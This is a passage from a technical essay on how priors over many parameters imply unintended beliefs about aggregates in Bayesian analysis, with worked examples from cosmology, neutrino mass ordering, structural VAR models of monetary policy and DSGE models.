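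She should not fix k in advance, because with 1,000 parts that would nearly determine how much the rates differ. Brewer makes a similar point with 100 quantities that each have an independent uniform prior from −100 to 100. These priors imply that the sum of the quantities' squares is about 333,000, give or take 9%. He replaces them with normal priors that share an unknown mean and standard deviation, which makes both the sum and the sum of squares properly uncertain.

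Brewer also shows how hierarchical priors relate to reweighting. Take n positive quantities with flat priors, and suppose that we know only the expected value of their average, μ, which is far below the upper limit. The maximum-entropy prior then gives each quantity an independent exponential distribution with mean μ. If μ is itself unknown, we average over its prior, and the result is

p(x) = q(x) × g(average of x)

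for some function g. This has the same form as a reweighted prior, so the hierarchical prior is also the smallest change to q that gives the average its new distribution.

The analyst chooses a prior for μ and accepts whatever distribution it implies for the average, instead of specifying that distribution exactly. This way, she never has to divide by a density too small to estimate. In Brewer's example with 100 quantities, a prior that is flat in log μ from −5 to 5 implies a prior for the average that is close to flat on the same scale.

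The same idea works for the engineer's 1,000 rates, where direct reweighting would fail. She draws a mean m uniformly, then draws each rate θ from a density proportional to exp(λθ), with λ chosen so that the density has mean m. The average of the rates is then nearly uniform, and any two rates have a correlation of about 0.65.

### Starting from the aggregate

The third repair reverses the usual order. The analyst first puts a prior on the aggregate and then divides it among the parameters. The best-developed version is for regression, where the aggregate is R², the share of explained variance. *Bayesian Regression Using a Prior on the Model Fit* introduced the basic construction. For standardised predictors and noise variance σ², a common form is

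R² ~ Beta(a, b)

ω² = R²/(1 − R²)

βⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²φⱼω²), with φ₁ + … + φ_d = 1.

Here ω² is the total variance the predictors are expected to contribute, relative to the noise, and φⱼ is predictor j's share of ω².

Riha and colleagues use a = 1 and b = 2, which puts 95% of the prior probability on values of R² between 1% and 84%. With 50 predictors, independent standard normal priors had put R² in a narrow range near 98%. If R² is 1/3, then ω² is 0.5, so with equal shares and σ = 1, each of 50 coefficients has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. With 500 predictors, the standard deviation would be 0.03 and the prior on R² would stay the same. The R² value drawn at the start only sets the widths of the coefficients' priors, so the R² of any particular set of coefficients differs a little from it. The expected value of ω² is a/(b − 1), so the average contribution of the predictors is finite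 only if b is greater than 1.

Logistic regression has no noise variance, so Riha and colleagues substituted an approximation, which is 4 when half the cases are yes. With this change, they could include all 30 predictors without losing accuracy, as in their linear simulation.

*Translating predictive distributions into informative priors* (2023) describes an alternative that keeps a familiar family of priors and adjusts its settings until the implied distribution of R² matches the one the analyst wants. The match can only be as close as the family allows. For example, normal priors with one fixed width cannot make R² uncertain when there are many predictors.

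Dividing the explained variance among a model's terms also introduces beliefs. Suppose a model has ten predictors and the 45 interactions between pairs of them, and the analyst gives the 55 shares a uniform Dirichlet prior. This prior implies that the interactions together account for 82% of the explained variance, give or take 5 percentage points. Few analysts would expect interactions to matter that much, but the prior implies near certainty that they do, even though the analyst was trying to be vague about R².

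Recent versions give the analyst more control over this step. *R2 Priors for Grouped Variance Decomposition in High-dimensional Regression* (2025) divides the variance among groups of predictors first and then within each group. The analyst can treat the ten predictors as one group and the interactions as another, and put a flat prior on the split of variance between them.

*Proximal R2 Priors for Structured Variance Allocation* (Aguilar, Kohns and colleagues, 2026) describes a prior that lets the analyst state how the shares should relate to one another. For example, she can specify that an interaction's share should be no larger than the geometric mean of its two predictors' shares. The prior gives more weight to shares that satisfy this condition but does not exclude others, so the data can outweigh it. Aguilar and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, the posterior still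 converges to the true coefficients when those coefficients violate the stated relationship. In their simulations, the method predicted better than established alternatives even when the relationship held only approximately. But equal shares also satisfy the condition, so the condition alone would not lower the 82%.

Linking every coefficient to one aggregate can also be a mistake. In a randomised trial, an analyst may know something about the treatment effect that has nothing to do with the other predictors. Riha and colleagues found that predictions can get worse if the prior links such a coefficient to the others.

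### Reionisation

Cosmologists have measured how one of these repairs changes a real result. During the first billion years after the Big Bang, light from early stars and galaxies stripped the electrons from most of the hydrogen in the universe, a process called reionisation. The free electrons scattered some of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. The optical depth, τ, measures the total scattering. A fraction exp(−τ) of the radiation reaches us unscattered, so τ = 0.06 means electrons scattered about 6% of it.

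Cosmologists can reconstruct the history of reionisation by adding several patterns to a reference curve, with a flat prior on the size of each pattern. The optical depth is then a weighted sum of these sizes plus a constant. Millea and Bouchet (2018), in *Cosmic Microwave Background Constraints in Light of Priors Over Reionization Histories*, simulated from these priors and found that they imply an optical depth of about 0.20, give or take 0.07. The spread shrank as they added patterns.

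Heinrich and colleagues used this method in 2017 on data from the Planck satellite. Their estimate of τ was almost one standard error higher than that from a simpler model, which assumes a single rapid transition and a flat prior on τ. They also reported evidence that reionisation began unusually early. Millea and Bouchet reproduced both results, then divided out the induced prior using the reweighting formula above and tightened the limits that keep the reconstructed histories physically possible.

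| Quantity | Flat priors on the patterns | Flat prior on the quantity, tighter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of τ over the simpler model | almost 1 standard error | 0.3 standard errors |
| Evidence for early reionisation | 2.1 standard errors | 1.4 standard errors |

The estimate of τ after both changes was 0.085 ± 0.018, compared with 0.080 ± 0.017 for the simpler model. The tighter limits account for part of the difference. According to the slope formula given earlier, a normal prior with mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.07 should raise an estimate near 0.08 by about 0.4 standard errors, which is somewhat more than half of the reduction in τ.

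More precise Planck data then removed the remaining evidence for early reionisation, whichever method Millea and Bouchet used. But their estimate of τ still depended slightly on the prior. In a more flexible model, they got 0.058 ± 0.009 with a flat prior on τ and 0.062 ± 0.009 with flat priors on the points that define the curve. They considered both priors reasonable and treated the difference, 0.4 standard errors, as an extra source of uncertainty. They forecast that this difference would shift a future measurement of the total neutrino mass by about 0.3 standard errors.

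### Neutrino masses

The priors on the three neutrino masses have caused a longer dispute. Laboratory experiments measure the differences between the squared masses but not the masses themselves, and two arrangements are possible. In the normal ordering, two masses are lighter and one is heavier, and their sum is at least 0.059 electronvolts (eV). In the inverted ordering, two are heavier and one is lighter, and the sum is at least 0.099 eV. Cosmological data mainly constrain the sum.

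In 2017, Fergus Simpson, Raul Jimenez and colleagues claimed strong evidence for the normal ordering of the neutrino masses. At the time, cosmology only limited the sum of the three masses to less than about 0.13 eV, which both orderings can satisfy. Their prior drew the logarithms of the masses from a common normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. The inverted ordering is an unlikely coincidence under such a prior, because when the sum is near its minimum, two of the masses must be close to 0.05 eV and differ by only about 1.5%. The shared unknowns made the overall level of the masses uncertain, but a near tie remained improbable, so the prior still strongly favored the normal ordering.

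According to Handley and Millea, Schwetz and colleagues traced the claim mostly to this prior, and several other priors weakened the claim. Handley and Millea add that independent priors on the logarithms of the masses imply a belief about the sum that an analyst may not intend, and they use reweighting to change that belief. In their example, the typical sum was too high under the original prior, and the correction added a long tail of very small masses. They present this as a demonstration, not as the best prior for neutrinos.

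The data are now much stronger. In *From Evidence to Evident*, Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues (2026) use a cosmological limit of 0.0642 eV on the sum of the masses, at 95% confidence, which is well below the minimum for the inverted ordering. The group includes the main researchers behind the 2017 claim. They compared four priors, which put the masses on a linear or logarithmic scale, with or without a shared distribution. The Bayes factor, the probability of the data under the normal ordering divided by their probability under the inverted one, was above 100 for all four. It exceeded 460 even for a prior chosen to be conservative. The choice of scale still changed the Bayes factor about tenfold, while the shared distribution made little difference.

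Much of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments, which alone favour the normal ordering by a likelihood ratio of about 110. Under the conservative prior, the cosmological limit therefore strengthens the evidence by only a factor of about four.

Jimenez and colleagues assume that the cosmological limit is right, but it may not be. The normal curve they fit to the cosmological data peaks at a sum of neutrino masses of −0.036 eV, which is impossible, and even the smallest sum that the normal ordering allows lies 2.2 standard deviations above that peak. An error in the cosmological model might be pushing the estimate down, which would make the inverted ordering look less likely than it should. When Jimenez and colleagues allowed the strength of dark energy to change over time, the peak rose to 0.032 eV and the evidence for the normal ordering weakened, though the Bayes factor was still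 above 40.

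## Can one prior serve every question?

Each of these repairs starts from an aggregate the analyst chooses, so she may still hold a strange belief about one she did not choose. She cannot avoid this problem by using a prior that is vague about everything, because no such prior exists.

### Flat for one quantity but not for another

Let θ be the failure rate of one type of part. If a machine contains two such parts that fail independently, both fail with probability θ². A uniform prior on θ gives a probability of 1/2 that θ² is below 1/4, whereas a uniform prior on θ² gives 1/4, so an engineer has to choose between the two priors.

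With 100 rates, she also has to choose whether to put a uniform prior on the individual rates or on their average. The average has the same variance as a single rate only if all the rates are perfectly correlated, so she can give every rate and the average a uniform prior only if she is certain that all 100 rates are equal.

A shared unknown makes the average and the spread of the parameters uncertain, but the prior can still imply a strong belief about the shape of their distribution. Ritov and colleagues give the parameters independent normal priors with a common unknown standard deviation. They compute the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. This ratio is 3 for a normal distribution and 1.8 for a uniform one. The prior probability that it is below 2.5 is 82% with 5 parameters, 27% with 50 and 0.25% with 500. With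 500 parameters, the prior therefore almost rules out a uniform distribution, even though it leaves the scale open.

### Reference priors

Objective Bayesians use a formal rule to derive priors from the model rather than from anyone's opinions. Their leading method, which José Bernardo introduced in 1979, produces *reference priors*. Sivaganesan (2015) explains in *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* that a reference prior maximises the information missing before the experiment, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between prior and posterior as the data grow without limit.

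For a single failure rate, the reference prior is the Jeffreys prior, with density proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). The engineer therefore no longer has to choose between θ and θ². But with several parameters, she must name the quantity of interest to get a reference prior, and different quantities generally lead to different priors.

In Stein's example of 100 means, the reference prior depends on which quantity is being estimated. For any single mean, it is flat. But flat priors on all the means give an estimate of about 300 for the sum of their squares, when the true value is 100. The reference prior for that sum is flat on the length of the vector of means and treats all directions alike, and it gives an estimate near 100.

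But this prior can fail for a single mean. Suppose one mean is 10 and the other 99 are zero, so the sum of squares is again 100, and the measurement of the large mean happens to be 10. Flat priors give 10 ± 1 for that mean. The prior designed for the sum shrinks every measurement by about half and gives 5 ± 0.7.

Sivaganesan points out that switching priors between questions is inconvenient, and the number of priors can also be very large. In a table of probabilities, the reference prior depends on which cell is of interest and on how the analyst ranks the others. A table with ten cells therefore has more than 3.6 million reference priors, although all the priors for a given cell of interest lead to the same posterior for that cell's probability.

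### The search for an overall prior

In *Overall Objective Priors*, Berger and colleagues developed three methods for choosing a single prior meant to give reasonable answers to all the questions an analyst is likely to ask.

The simplest approach applies when every parameter has the same reference prior, which the analyst can then use for all of them. For a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, that prior is 1/σ. Berger and colleagues give a general condition for the parameters to share a reference prior. The Fisher information matrix must be diagonal, and each diagonal entry must be a function of its own parameter multiplied by a function of the others.

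A prior that suits the parameters may not suit quantities computed from them. For example, 1/σ is the reference prior for both μ and σ, but not for their ratio μ/σ. The method can also mislead if the parameters are unnatural. For two correlated normal variables, one unusual choice of five parameters leads to a common reference prior that works badly for the mean and standard deviation of one of the variables.

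The *reference distance* method is used when the reference priors differ. The analyst picks a family of candidate priors and finds the member whose posteriors are closest, on average, to the posteriors from the separate reference priors. If a table has m cells and n observations, with x of them in a given cell, the reference posterior for that cell's probability is Beta(x + 1/2, n − x + 1/2). A Dirichlet prior with all m parameters equal to a gives Beta(x + a, n − x + (m − 1)a).

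Berger and colleagues computed the average divergence between the two for tables of 10 to 1,000 cells and samples of 5 to 500. The best a was always about 0.8/m, which they round to 1/m. That choice gives all the cells together the weight of one imaginary observation. It fixes the sparse-table problem described earlier but implies a strong belief about the entropy. A good overall prior for the cells is therefore not a good prior for every function of them.

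In the *hierarchical* method, the analyst treats the weight *a* as unknown and derives a reference prior for it. Berger and colleagues show that in very large tables, the posterior for the total weight, *m* × *a*, depends on the data only through the number of observations and the number of different cells they fall in. With 1,000 observations, their formula puts the most probable total weight at about 11 imaginary observations if 50 cells are occupied, and about 400 if 500 are. Like the mixture of Dirichlet priors for estimating entropy, this method uses information about how often outcomes repeat.

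The reference prior for a also depends on the sample size. For sparse tables its median is about n/(3m), so an analyst planning to collect ten times as much data would start with a median ten times as large. Sivaganesan adds that the hierarchical method requires parameters that the analyst can reasonably treat as similar, and that the distance method may produce a prior that works poorly for some of the quantities it is meant for.

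In *Rejoinder*, their reply to the discussion of the paper, Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015) recommend using a common reference prior if one exists, otherwise the hierarchical method, and failing that the distance method. They suggest a geometric average of the separate reference priors as another fallback. They admit that after years of work they had concluded "we were not going to find the general solution to the problem". They think no prior can probably ever be optimal for everything, and that reasonable answers to the questions of interest may be the best one can hope for. When the unknown is a whole curve or distribution, even that may be impossible.

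They say they build complex models from simpler components and use a good overall prior for each component where they know one, although nothing guarantees that those priors suit the full model.

### Why one posterior must miss some total

The strongest argument that a single prior cannot serve every question comes from the *white-noise model*, a simplified version of estimating a curve. The unknowns are an infinite list of numbers β₁, β₂, …, which can stand for the sizes of the waves that make up the curve. The analyst measures each number once, with a normal error of standard deviation 1/√n. She also knows that the numbers shrink along the list, for example that βᵢ lies between −1/i and 1/i.

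She may want to know any weighted total g₁β₁ + g₂β₂ + …, where the squares of the weights add up to 1. If she estimates it by applying the same weights to the raw measurements, the standard error is 1/√n whatever the weights, or 0.01 when n = 10,000.

Ritov and colleagues prove that no prior confined to the known limits can match this for all weighted totals. With n = 10,000, the argument runs as follows:

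1. The posterior mean of a weighted total is the weighted total of the posterior means. One posterior therefore fixes the estimates of all the totals at once, and the analyst cannot adjust one without changing others.
2. Beyond the 200th number, the limits are less than half as wide as the measurement error. If the true βᵢ moves by some amount, its posterior mean moves on average by at most a quarter of that amount, because the ratio of the two movements is the average posterior variance divided by the error variance. The estimate therefore cannot be right at both limits. At one of them or the other, it is off by at least three-quarters of 1/i on average.
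3. Now let the true values lie at the limits where the estimates are worst, and choose weights proportional to 1/i, with signs that make all the errors add up. The estimated total is then off by at least 0.053, more than five standard errors of the simple estimate.

More precise measurements make the comparison worse. With n = 1,000,000, the error is at least 17 standard errors.

The theorem doesn't apply to an improper flat prior on every βᵢ, because its posterior means are the raw measurements. But this prior doesn't account for the known limits, and it is useless for estimating the whole curve because the squared errors of infinitely many measurements have an infinite sum. Estimating every βᵢ beyond the 100th as zero keeps that sum below about 0.02.

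A Bayesian might object that the weights were chosen to match the estimation errors, which would be an extraordinary coincidence under her prior. Ritov and colleagues reply with two unrelated images from a software package, a simulated jet of gas and a human spine. They added noise to the 110,100 pixels of the gas image and estimated them using independent normal priors, which reduced the mean squared error per pixel by about 35% (the paper prints 65%, which is the share that remains). They then computed a weighted total of these pixels, using the brightness of the spine image as weights. The typical error in this total was 1.04 with the noisy pixels and 19.01 with the Bayesian estimates, and almost all of the larger error was bias.

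The bias arose because the two images were correlated. Both contain large light and dark regions, and such patterns usually overlap more or less than average. Independent priors on the pixels make such a correlation very improbable, just as independent priors on selection and outcome make selection bias improbable. The example is less damaging than the theorem because it is common knowledge that neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar. A prior that included this knowledge would probably have done much better with these weights, although the theorem guarantees that it would fail for others.

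### The length of a vector

The companion result concerns the sum of squared effects. Suppose an analyst measures a million small effects, each with an error of standard deviation 1, and gives them independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. These priors imply that this sum is 10,000 ± 14. If the true sum is 20,000, the analyst can estimate it without using the prior by subtracting 1 from each squared measurement and adding up the results. This gives about 20,000, with a standard error of about 1,400, but the posterior gives 10,001 ± 14.

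Each measurement is so noisy that it makes sense to ignore it when estimating a single effect. The posterior mean of the sum of squares adds up the posterior means of the individual squares, so it ignores the data too. Ritov and colleagues call this range of problems "nonlocalizable", because one can estimate the sum but not its parts.

Giving the effects an unknown common standard deviation fixes the estimate of the sum, but not the estimate of every part of it. Suppose all of the 20,000 comes from the first 500,000 effects and the analyst asks about those alone. Her posterior divides the total almost equally between the two halves, so her estimate is about 10,000, although the data would support 20,000 ± 1,000. She could give each half its own standard deviation, but other subsets would have the same problem. Ritov and colleagues prove that if a prior leaves every component free, then for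 nearly every vector it can generate, the estimate of some weighted sum of squares has too large an error.

### Do priors that work still express beliefs?

In *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, Ritov distinguishes subjective Bayesians, whose priors represent their beliefs, from formal Bayesians, who choose priors for convenience or performance. He accepts that good formal Bayesian procedures are possible in most of his seven examples. But he argues that the priors those procedures need cannot be beliefs, because the priors depend on things that should not affect beliefs about the world, such as which quantity the analyst wants to estimate or how much data she has.

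One example is a study of patients from many hospitals. Each patient has a treatment dose X and an outcome Y, where

X = g + η

Y = h + ϑX + ε.

The hospital effects g and h are the same for all patients in a hospital, η and ε vary between patients, and ϑ is the effect of interest. Privacy rules hide the hospitals' names, but the analyst knows which patients shared a hospital. With two patients per hospital, she can estimate ϑ by regressing the difference in their outcomes on the difference in their doses. This works for any values of the hospital effects because they cancel.

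Suppose some hospitals contribute only one patient. A cautious frequentist discards them, but a subjective Bayesian who sees no connection between the number of patients and the hospital effects has no reason to. Under her prior, these hospitals are a random subset, so she can use them to learn how g and h are related.

For example, suppose 10,000 hospitals contribute two patients each and another 10,000 contribute one, and that g, h, η and ε all have variance 1. Let g and h be unrelated in the two-patient hospitals but have a correlation of 0.3 in the one-patient hospitals. Using all the data with a common distribution for the hospital effects narrows her interval for ϑ by about 2%, but it shifts the estimate by about 0.023, or 2.4 posterior standard deviations, so her 95% interval would contain the true effect only about a third of the time.

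Ritov describes a simple fix in which the distribution of the hospital effects depends on the number of patients. The one-patient hospitals then carry no information about ϑ. He says this prior protects well against an accidental correlation but does not express the analyst's view of the world.

That seems too strict here. An honest analyst could allow for a small difference between the two groups of hospitals. If she let the covariance of g and h differ between them, with a prior standard deviation of 0.1 for the difference, the shift would fall to about 0.001. Ritov himself allows, in another example, that an honest Bayesian may assume a weak dependence. But the analyst has to think of this split in advance.

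His case is stronger for regressions with more predictors than observations. A well-known prior for such models makes each additional active predictor far less probable. With 10,000 predictors and the constants in its formula set to 1, a model with 50 active predictors has a prior probability of at most about 10⁻²⁰⁰. Statisticians use such priors even when they expect many active predictors, because the penalty offsets the enormous number of possible models. These prior probabilities are therefore hard to interpret as anyone's beliefs.

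### Priors as modelling assumptions

Many Bayesians would answer that a prior need not be a belief. Gelman made this argument in a 2012 blog post with the example of a bathroom scale that has a standard error of 0.1 kg. An analyst could give her own weight a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10,000 kg. Nobody believes this prior, which puts half its probability on negative weights, but it works for most purposes. Gelman regards the prior as part of the model, like the assumption that errors are normal. A prior may come from belief, convention, past studies or a wish for robustness, and the analyst should check it like any other assumption.

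This answers Ritov's philosophical charge, but it gives up the fair betting odds that subjective Bayesians value. Gelman says he would not bet on some of his priors, so the posterior probabilities they produce need not be fair odds. The scale is also an easy case, since a single measurement outweighs the prior by ten billion to one. In the white-noise model, the prior outweighs the measurements for almost every unknown, so it can still do harm when treated as an assumption, and checking it matters more.

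### Guarantees for chosen quantities

The critics agree that good priors exist for quantities chosen in advance. In the white-noise model, an analyst can rotate the axes so that the total of interest becomes one of the parameters, then give that parameter a flat prior and the rest a standard prior. Ritov and colleagues show that this allows her to estimate both the total and the curve well. They also prove that, under general conditions, some prior yields a procedure with nearly the best possible worst-case performance, even for a combination of two goals. But that prior depends on the goals, and their proof gives no practical way to construct it. The rotated prior also still fails for other totals.

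Semiparametric Bernstein–von Mises theorems give conditions under which the posterior for one quantity, in a model with a very large or infinite number of unknowns, approaches a normal distribution centred on an efficient estimate. Its 95% intervals then contain the truth about 95% of the time. An analyst can check these conditions for an existing prior. The usual proofs shift all the unknowns slightly in the direction that matters most for the quantity, and require the shift to have little effect on the likelihood averaged over the prior.

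Rosa (2026), in *Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems from Stein's method*, replaces this requirement with a *weighted divergence*, the rate at which prior probability spreads out or piles up along that direction. This gives explicit limits on how far the posterior can be from the normal distribution at a given sample size. It also identifies the bias the prior causes in linear and quadratic quantities.

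In Stein's example with 100 means, the sum of squares increases fastest when each mean μ moves away from zero at a rate of 2μ. Under flat priors, each dimension adds 2 to the divergence, for a total of 200, which equals the gap between the posterior mean of 300 and the true value of 100. Rosa corrects the quantity instead of the prior. Subtracting 200 from every posterior draw of the sum gives 100 ± 32, which is centred correctly but somewhat too wide, since the data support a standard error of about 24.

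Rosa concedes that a posterior can concentrate on the truth even when its intervals have the wrong coverage. An analyst therefore has to check the conditions for each quantity separately, and the correction for one quantity does not work for another.

### Intervals without a prior on nuisance parameters

A different approach is to leave most of the prior unspecified. Ritmeester (2026), in *No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals*, proposes reducing the data to a summary whose distribution depends only on the parameter of interest. The analyst can then apply Bayes' theorem to the summary with a prior for that parameter alone.

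For example, the engineer may want to know what share of parts last more than five years. The number of such parts in her sample has a binomial distribution, whatever the shape of the lifetime distribution. If 100 of 1,000 parts last that long, a uniform prior on the share gives an estimate of 10.1%, give or take 0.9 percentage points. In the earlier example, an analyst who put an exponential prior on the concentration of a Dirichlet process estimated this share at 22.7%, even with unlimited data.

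Stein's problem also has a suitable summary, the sum of squared measurements. Its distribution depends only on the sum of squared means, so a prior on that sum is enough. A flat prior on the length of the vector of means gives the same answer as the reference prior, without requiring the analyst to treat all directions as equally likely.

The method also turns any hypothesis test into a Bayes factor. If a test rejects a true null hypothesis 5% of the time and detects the alternative 80% of the time, a rejection multiplies the odds in favour of the alternative by 0.80/0.05, or 16. Someone who knows only that the test did not reject should multiply those odds by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

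Ritmeester acknowledges that the analyst can hold a 95% belief in such an interval after seeing the interval, but not necessarily after inspecting the full data, which may contain evidence missing from the summary. She also needs a summary whose distribution she knows or can bound, and each new question may need a different one. If she answers many questions this way, her separate priors must still be compatible with a single joint prior. A uniform prior for each of 100 failure rates and another for their average would again commit her to believing that all the rates are equal.

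## What do large forecasting and simulation models assume about totals?

Economists who model monetary policy have argued for more than a decade about whether to put a flat prior on the individual parameters or on the aggregate.

### Monetary policy and random rotations

A vector autoregression predicts several economic series, such as output, inflation and interest rates, from their own recent values. Its prediction errors are usually correlated. Economists explain them as mixtures of separate causes called structural shocks, such as an unexpected change in monetary policy or a jump in the price of oil. In symbols,

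u = Lε and Σ = LL′.

Here u is the vector of prediction errors, Σ is their covariance matrix, and ε is the vector of shocks, which are independent with variance 1. The entry of L in row i and column j is the immediate response of series i to a shock j of typical size.

The data determine Σ but not L. If Q is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), then LQ gives the same Σ as L and fits the data equally well. These matrices form a many-dimensional ridge of the kind described earlier. Economists narrow the choice with sign restrictions, for example that a surprise rise in interest rates must not raise prices. They usually draw Σ from its posterior and Q from a uniform distribution over all orthogonal matrices, then discard any draw that violates the restrictions.

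Christiane Baumeister and James Hamilton objected in 2015 that this uniform prior expresses definite beliefs about the responses. Take one series' immediate response to one shock and divide it by the standard deviation of that series' prediction error. Before any sign restrictions, the result x is distributed like one coordinate of a random unit vector. With n series its density is proportional to

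(1 − x²)^((n − 3)/2), for x between −1 and 1.

This density is highest at the two ends when n = 2, is flat when n = 3, and peaks at zero for larger n. The square of x is the share of the series' error variance that the shock explains.

| Number of series | Expected share explained by one shock | Chance that the share exceeds a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 6 | 17% | 25% |
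| 20 | 5% | 2% |

An economist who adds series to describe the economy more fully becomes more certain that monetary policy has little immediate effect on any one of them. This happens for the same geometric reason that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. More observations would not correct the belief, because every rotation fits the data equally well. Baumeister and Hamilton recommended putting priors directly on quantities that economists have studied, such as the elasticities of supply and demand.

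### The reply

In *Uniform Priors for Impulse Responses* (2022, published in *Econometrica* in 2025), Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner defend the uniform prior by arguing that economists usually care about the whole pattern of responses. They prove that, for any given Σ, the joint prior on all the responses is uniform over the patterns compatible with Σ exactly when Q is uniform and independent of the other parameters. Any other prior on Q would favour some patterns over others that fit the data just as well.

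In their example, which has two series and no lags, the compatible matrices form two circles in four-dimensional space, and a uniform Q spreads the probability evenly around them. The first series responds to the two shocks by c × cos θ and c × sin θ, where c is the standard deviation of its prediction error and θ is the angle of rotation. Each response, taken alone, has a 29% chance of exceeding 90% of its largest possible size, compared with 10% under a flat prior.

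An economist could give the response to the first shock a flat prior by choosing a density for θ proportional to |sin θ|. The response to the second shock would then have a 44% chance of exceeding 90% of its maximum, and its chance of being near zero (within a tenth of its maximum) would fall from 6% to 0.5%. Arias and colleagues prove that no distribution for θ gives both responses flat priors, a point they credit to Baumeister and Hamilton.

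Despite the theorem, the original criticism therefore still applies to anyone who reports one response at a time. The theorem also holds only for certain descriptions of the economy. Arias and colleagues show that a uniform joint prior can require a non-uniform prior on Q when the list of quantities includes elasticities, which are ratios of responses.

Arias and colleagues also derive the prior that is flat over all the responses without fixing Σ first. Its density over the autoregression's parameters is proportional to the determinant of Σ raised to the power (m − 3)/2, where m is the number of terms on the right-hand side of each equation. With four series, four lags and a constant, m is 17 and the power is 7, so doubling every entry of Σ multiplies the density by 2²⁸, or about 270 million. They do not recommend this prior for every purpose, partly because it implies that economic series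 have little persistence.

They applied it to US data from 1984 to 2007, using a model with technology, demand, supply and monetary policy shocks. Most of the 68% intervals for individual responses excluded zero. But the joint 68% set for all the responses included zero at every horizon where the sign restrictions did not rule it out. An economist who read the intervals one at a time would have thought the data much more decisive than they were.

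*Large SVARs* (2025) gives a further reason to prefer the uniform prior. Suppose two researchers share a prior for Σ but impose different sign restrictions. Under the usual method, they still agree on the relative probability of any two response patterns that both of them allow. If they instead spread probability evenly over the allowed rotations separately for each Σ, the ratio of their priors varies from one pattern to another, because the size of the allowed set varies with Σ. *Large SVARs* found that this ratio differed across ten matrices that satisfied both sets of restrictions.

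### A covariance of 0.05

In 2018, Baumeister and Hamilton fitted a model of the output gap (the difference between actual and sustainable output), inflation and the federal funds rate, using the usual method without sign restrictions. The results suggested that a policy shock that raises the interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point is more likely to increase output than to reduce it. They attributed this to the implicit prior on rotations.

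Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner (2026), in *Inference Based on Scale, Label, and Economic Restrictions*, trace the result to a hidden sign restriction. Scaling the shock so that it raises the interest rate fixes its sign as well as its size. When they scaled the shocks to have variance 1 instead, the output response was centred on zero. The response also depended on the covariance between the prediction errors for the interest rate and the output gap. Its median was positive at the estimated covariance of 0.05, but the response became symmetric when they set the covariance to zero.

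A short calculation shows how these pieces fit together. If the two prediction errors have correlation ρ and Q is uniform, the probability that output rises, given that the interest rate rises, is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

With ρ = 0.3, this is 60%. The uniform prior treats a policy shock like a random mixture of everything that moves the economy. Central banks tend to raise rates when the economy is strong, so interest rates and output often differ from forecasts in the same direction, and the method attributes some of that pattern to policy.

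Arias and colleagues conclude that the uniform prior is not responsible for the asymmetry, which seems too generous to the prior. The covariance comes from the data, but the prior on rotations turns it into a claim about cause and effect. An economist who assumed that policy cannot affect output within the same quarter would get a response of zero from the same covariance.

### When the prior on rotations matters

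How much harm the prior does depends on how many rotations the restrictions leave. Inoue and Kilian (2024), in *When Is the Use of Gaussian-inverse Wishart-Haar Priors Appropriate?*, measured this by estimating the range of responses that could be produced by varying the prior on rotations. In the three-series model without restrictions, the range for the immediate output response was 0.964 percentage points wide, and the usual estimate could be off by up to 0.487 points. Sign restrictions on the immediate responses cut the largest possible error to 0.283. Also specifying the sign of the policy shock in six historical quarters reduced the range to 0.089 and the largest possible error to 0.059, which they consider too small to matter for policy.

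The width of the range also depends on the data. In a simple model of supply and demand with errors of variance 1, the range of possible responses of quantity to a demand shock has width 1 if the errors in price and quantity are uncorrelated. Under the same sign restrictions, the width falls to 0.87 at a correlation of −0.5 and to 0.045 at −0.999.

Inoue and Kilian then examined Harald Uhlig's larger 2005 model. Two years after a monetary tightening, the probability that output is lower could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the prior for the rotations. When they added restrictions based on historical episodes, the range narrowed to 69% to 100%. This result depends mostly on the added restrictions, and Inoue and Kilian do not vouch for the ones they used in the three-series model. Still, readers can dispute a stated assumption about a particular quarter more easily than a belief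 implied by a distribution over rotations.

In *The Conventional Impulse Response Prior in VAR Models with Sign Restrictions*, Inoue and Kilian (2025) recommend simulating and publishing the induced prior on the impulse responses. They object that critics examined this prior with Σ fixed, whereas economists are also uncertain about Σ. In the published models they simulated, the induced priors did not look unreasonable. Their objection matters most when data are scarce. With a long sample, Σ is nearly known, and the data cannot change the prior conditional on Σ.

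### Structural models and observable aggregates

Central banks also use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive the behaviour of the whole economy from assumptions about households and firms. Some of the models' parameters describe shocks that nobody observes directly. Del Negro and Schorfheide pointed out that economists find it hard to form beliefs about how such parameters are correlated, so most assume independence.

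Suppose a model includes a productivity shock that keeps a fraction r of its value each quarter and adds a new disturbance with standard deviation s. The long-run standard deviation of productivity is then s/√(1 − r²). If s is 1%, the long-run standard deviation is 1.2% when r = 0.5 and 7.1% when r = 0.99. An economist who believes that productivity varies by about 2% needs s to be about 1.7% in the first case and 0.3% in the second. A belief about the observable aggregate therefore implies a strong negative relationship between r and s, which independent priors leave out.

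Del Negro and Schorfheide (2008), in *Forming priors for DSGE models*, build dependence between parameters into the prior. The economist states beliefs about long-run relationships and about the variances and covariances of observable series. Their method multiplies an initial prior by a measure of how closely each parameter set's implied values match those beliefs, so closer matches get more weight. It does not divide out the prior that the initial prior already implied for the aggregates, so that implied prior still has some influence.

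Del Negro and Schorfheide used the method to study how slowly firms adjust prices and wages, which affects how strongly monetary policy influences output. A better prior made their assumptions easier to defend, but their assessment of price and wage rigidity still changed with the prior. They concluded that standard macroeconomic data cannot distinguish between theories that give the two rigidities different importance.

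Economists can also compare the induced priors with data before fitting the model. In 2010, John Geweke proposed comparing a structural model's priors for chosen aggregates with estimates from a more flexible statistical model. Kano turned this check into a way of updating the parameters and applied it to 21 variances, covariances and similar quantities for the United States. Removing the government-spending shock lowered the model's score, but removing either the technology shock or the monetary policy shock raised it. Adding a source of uncertainty therefore does not necessarily make a model's implied priors on aggregates more realistic.

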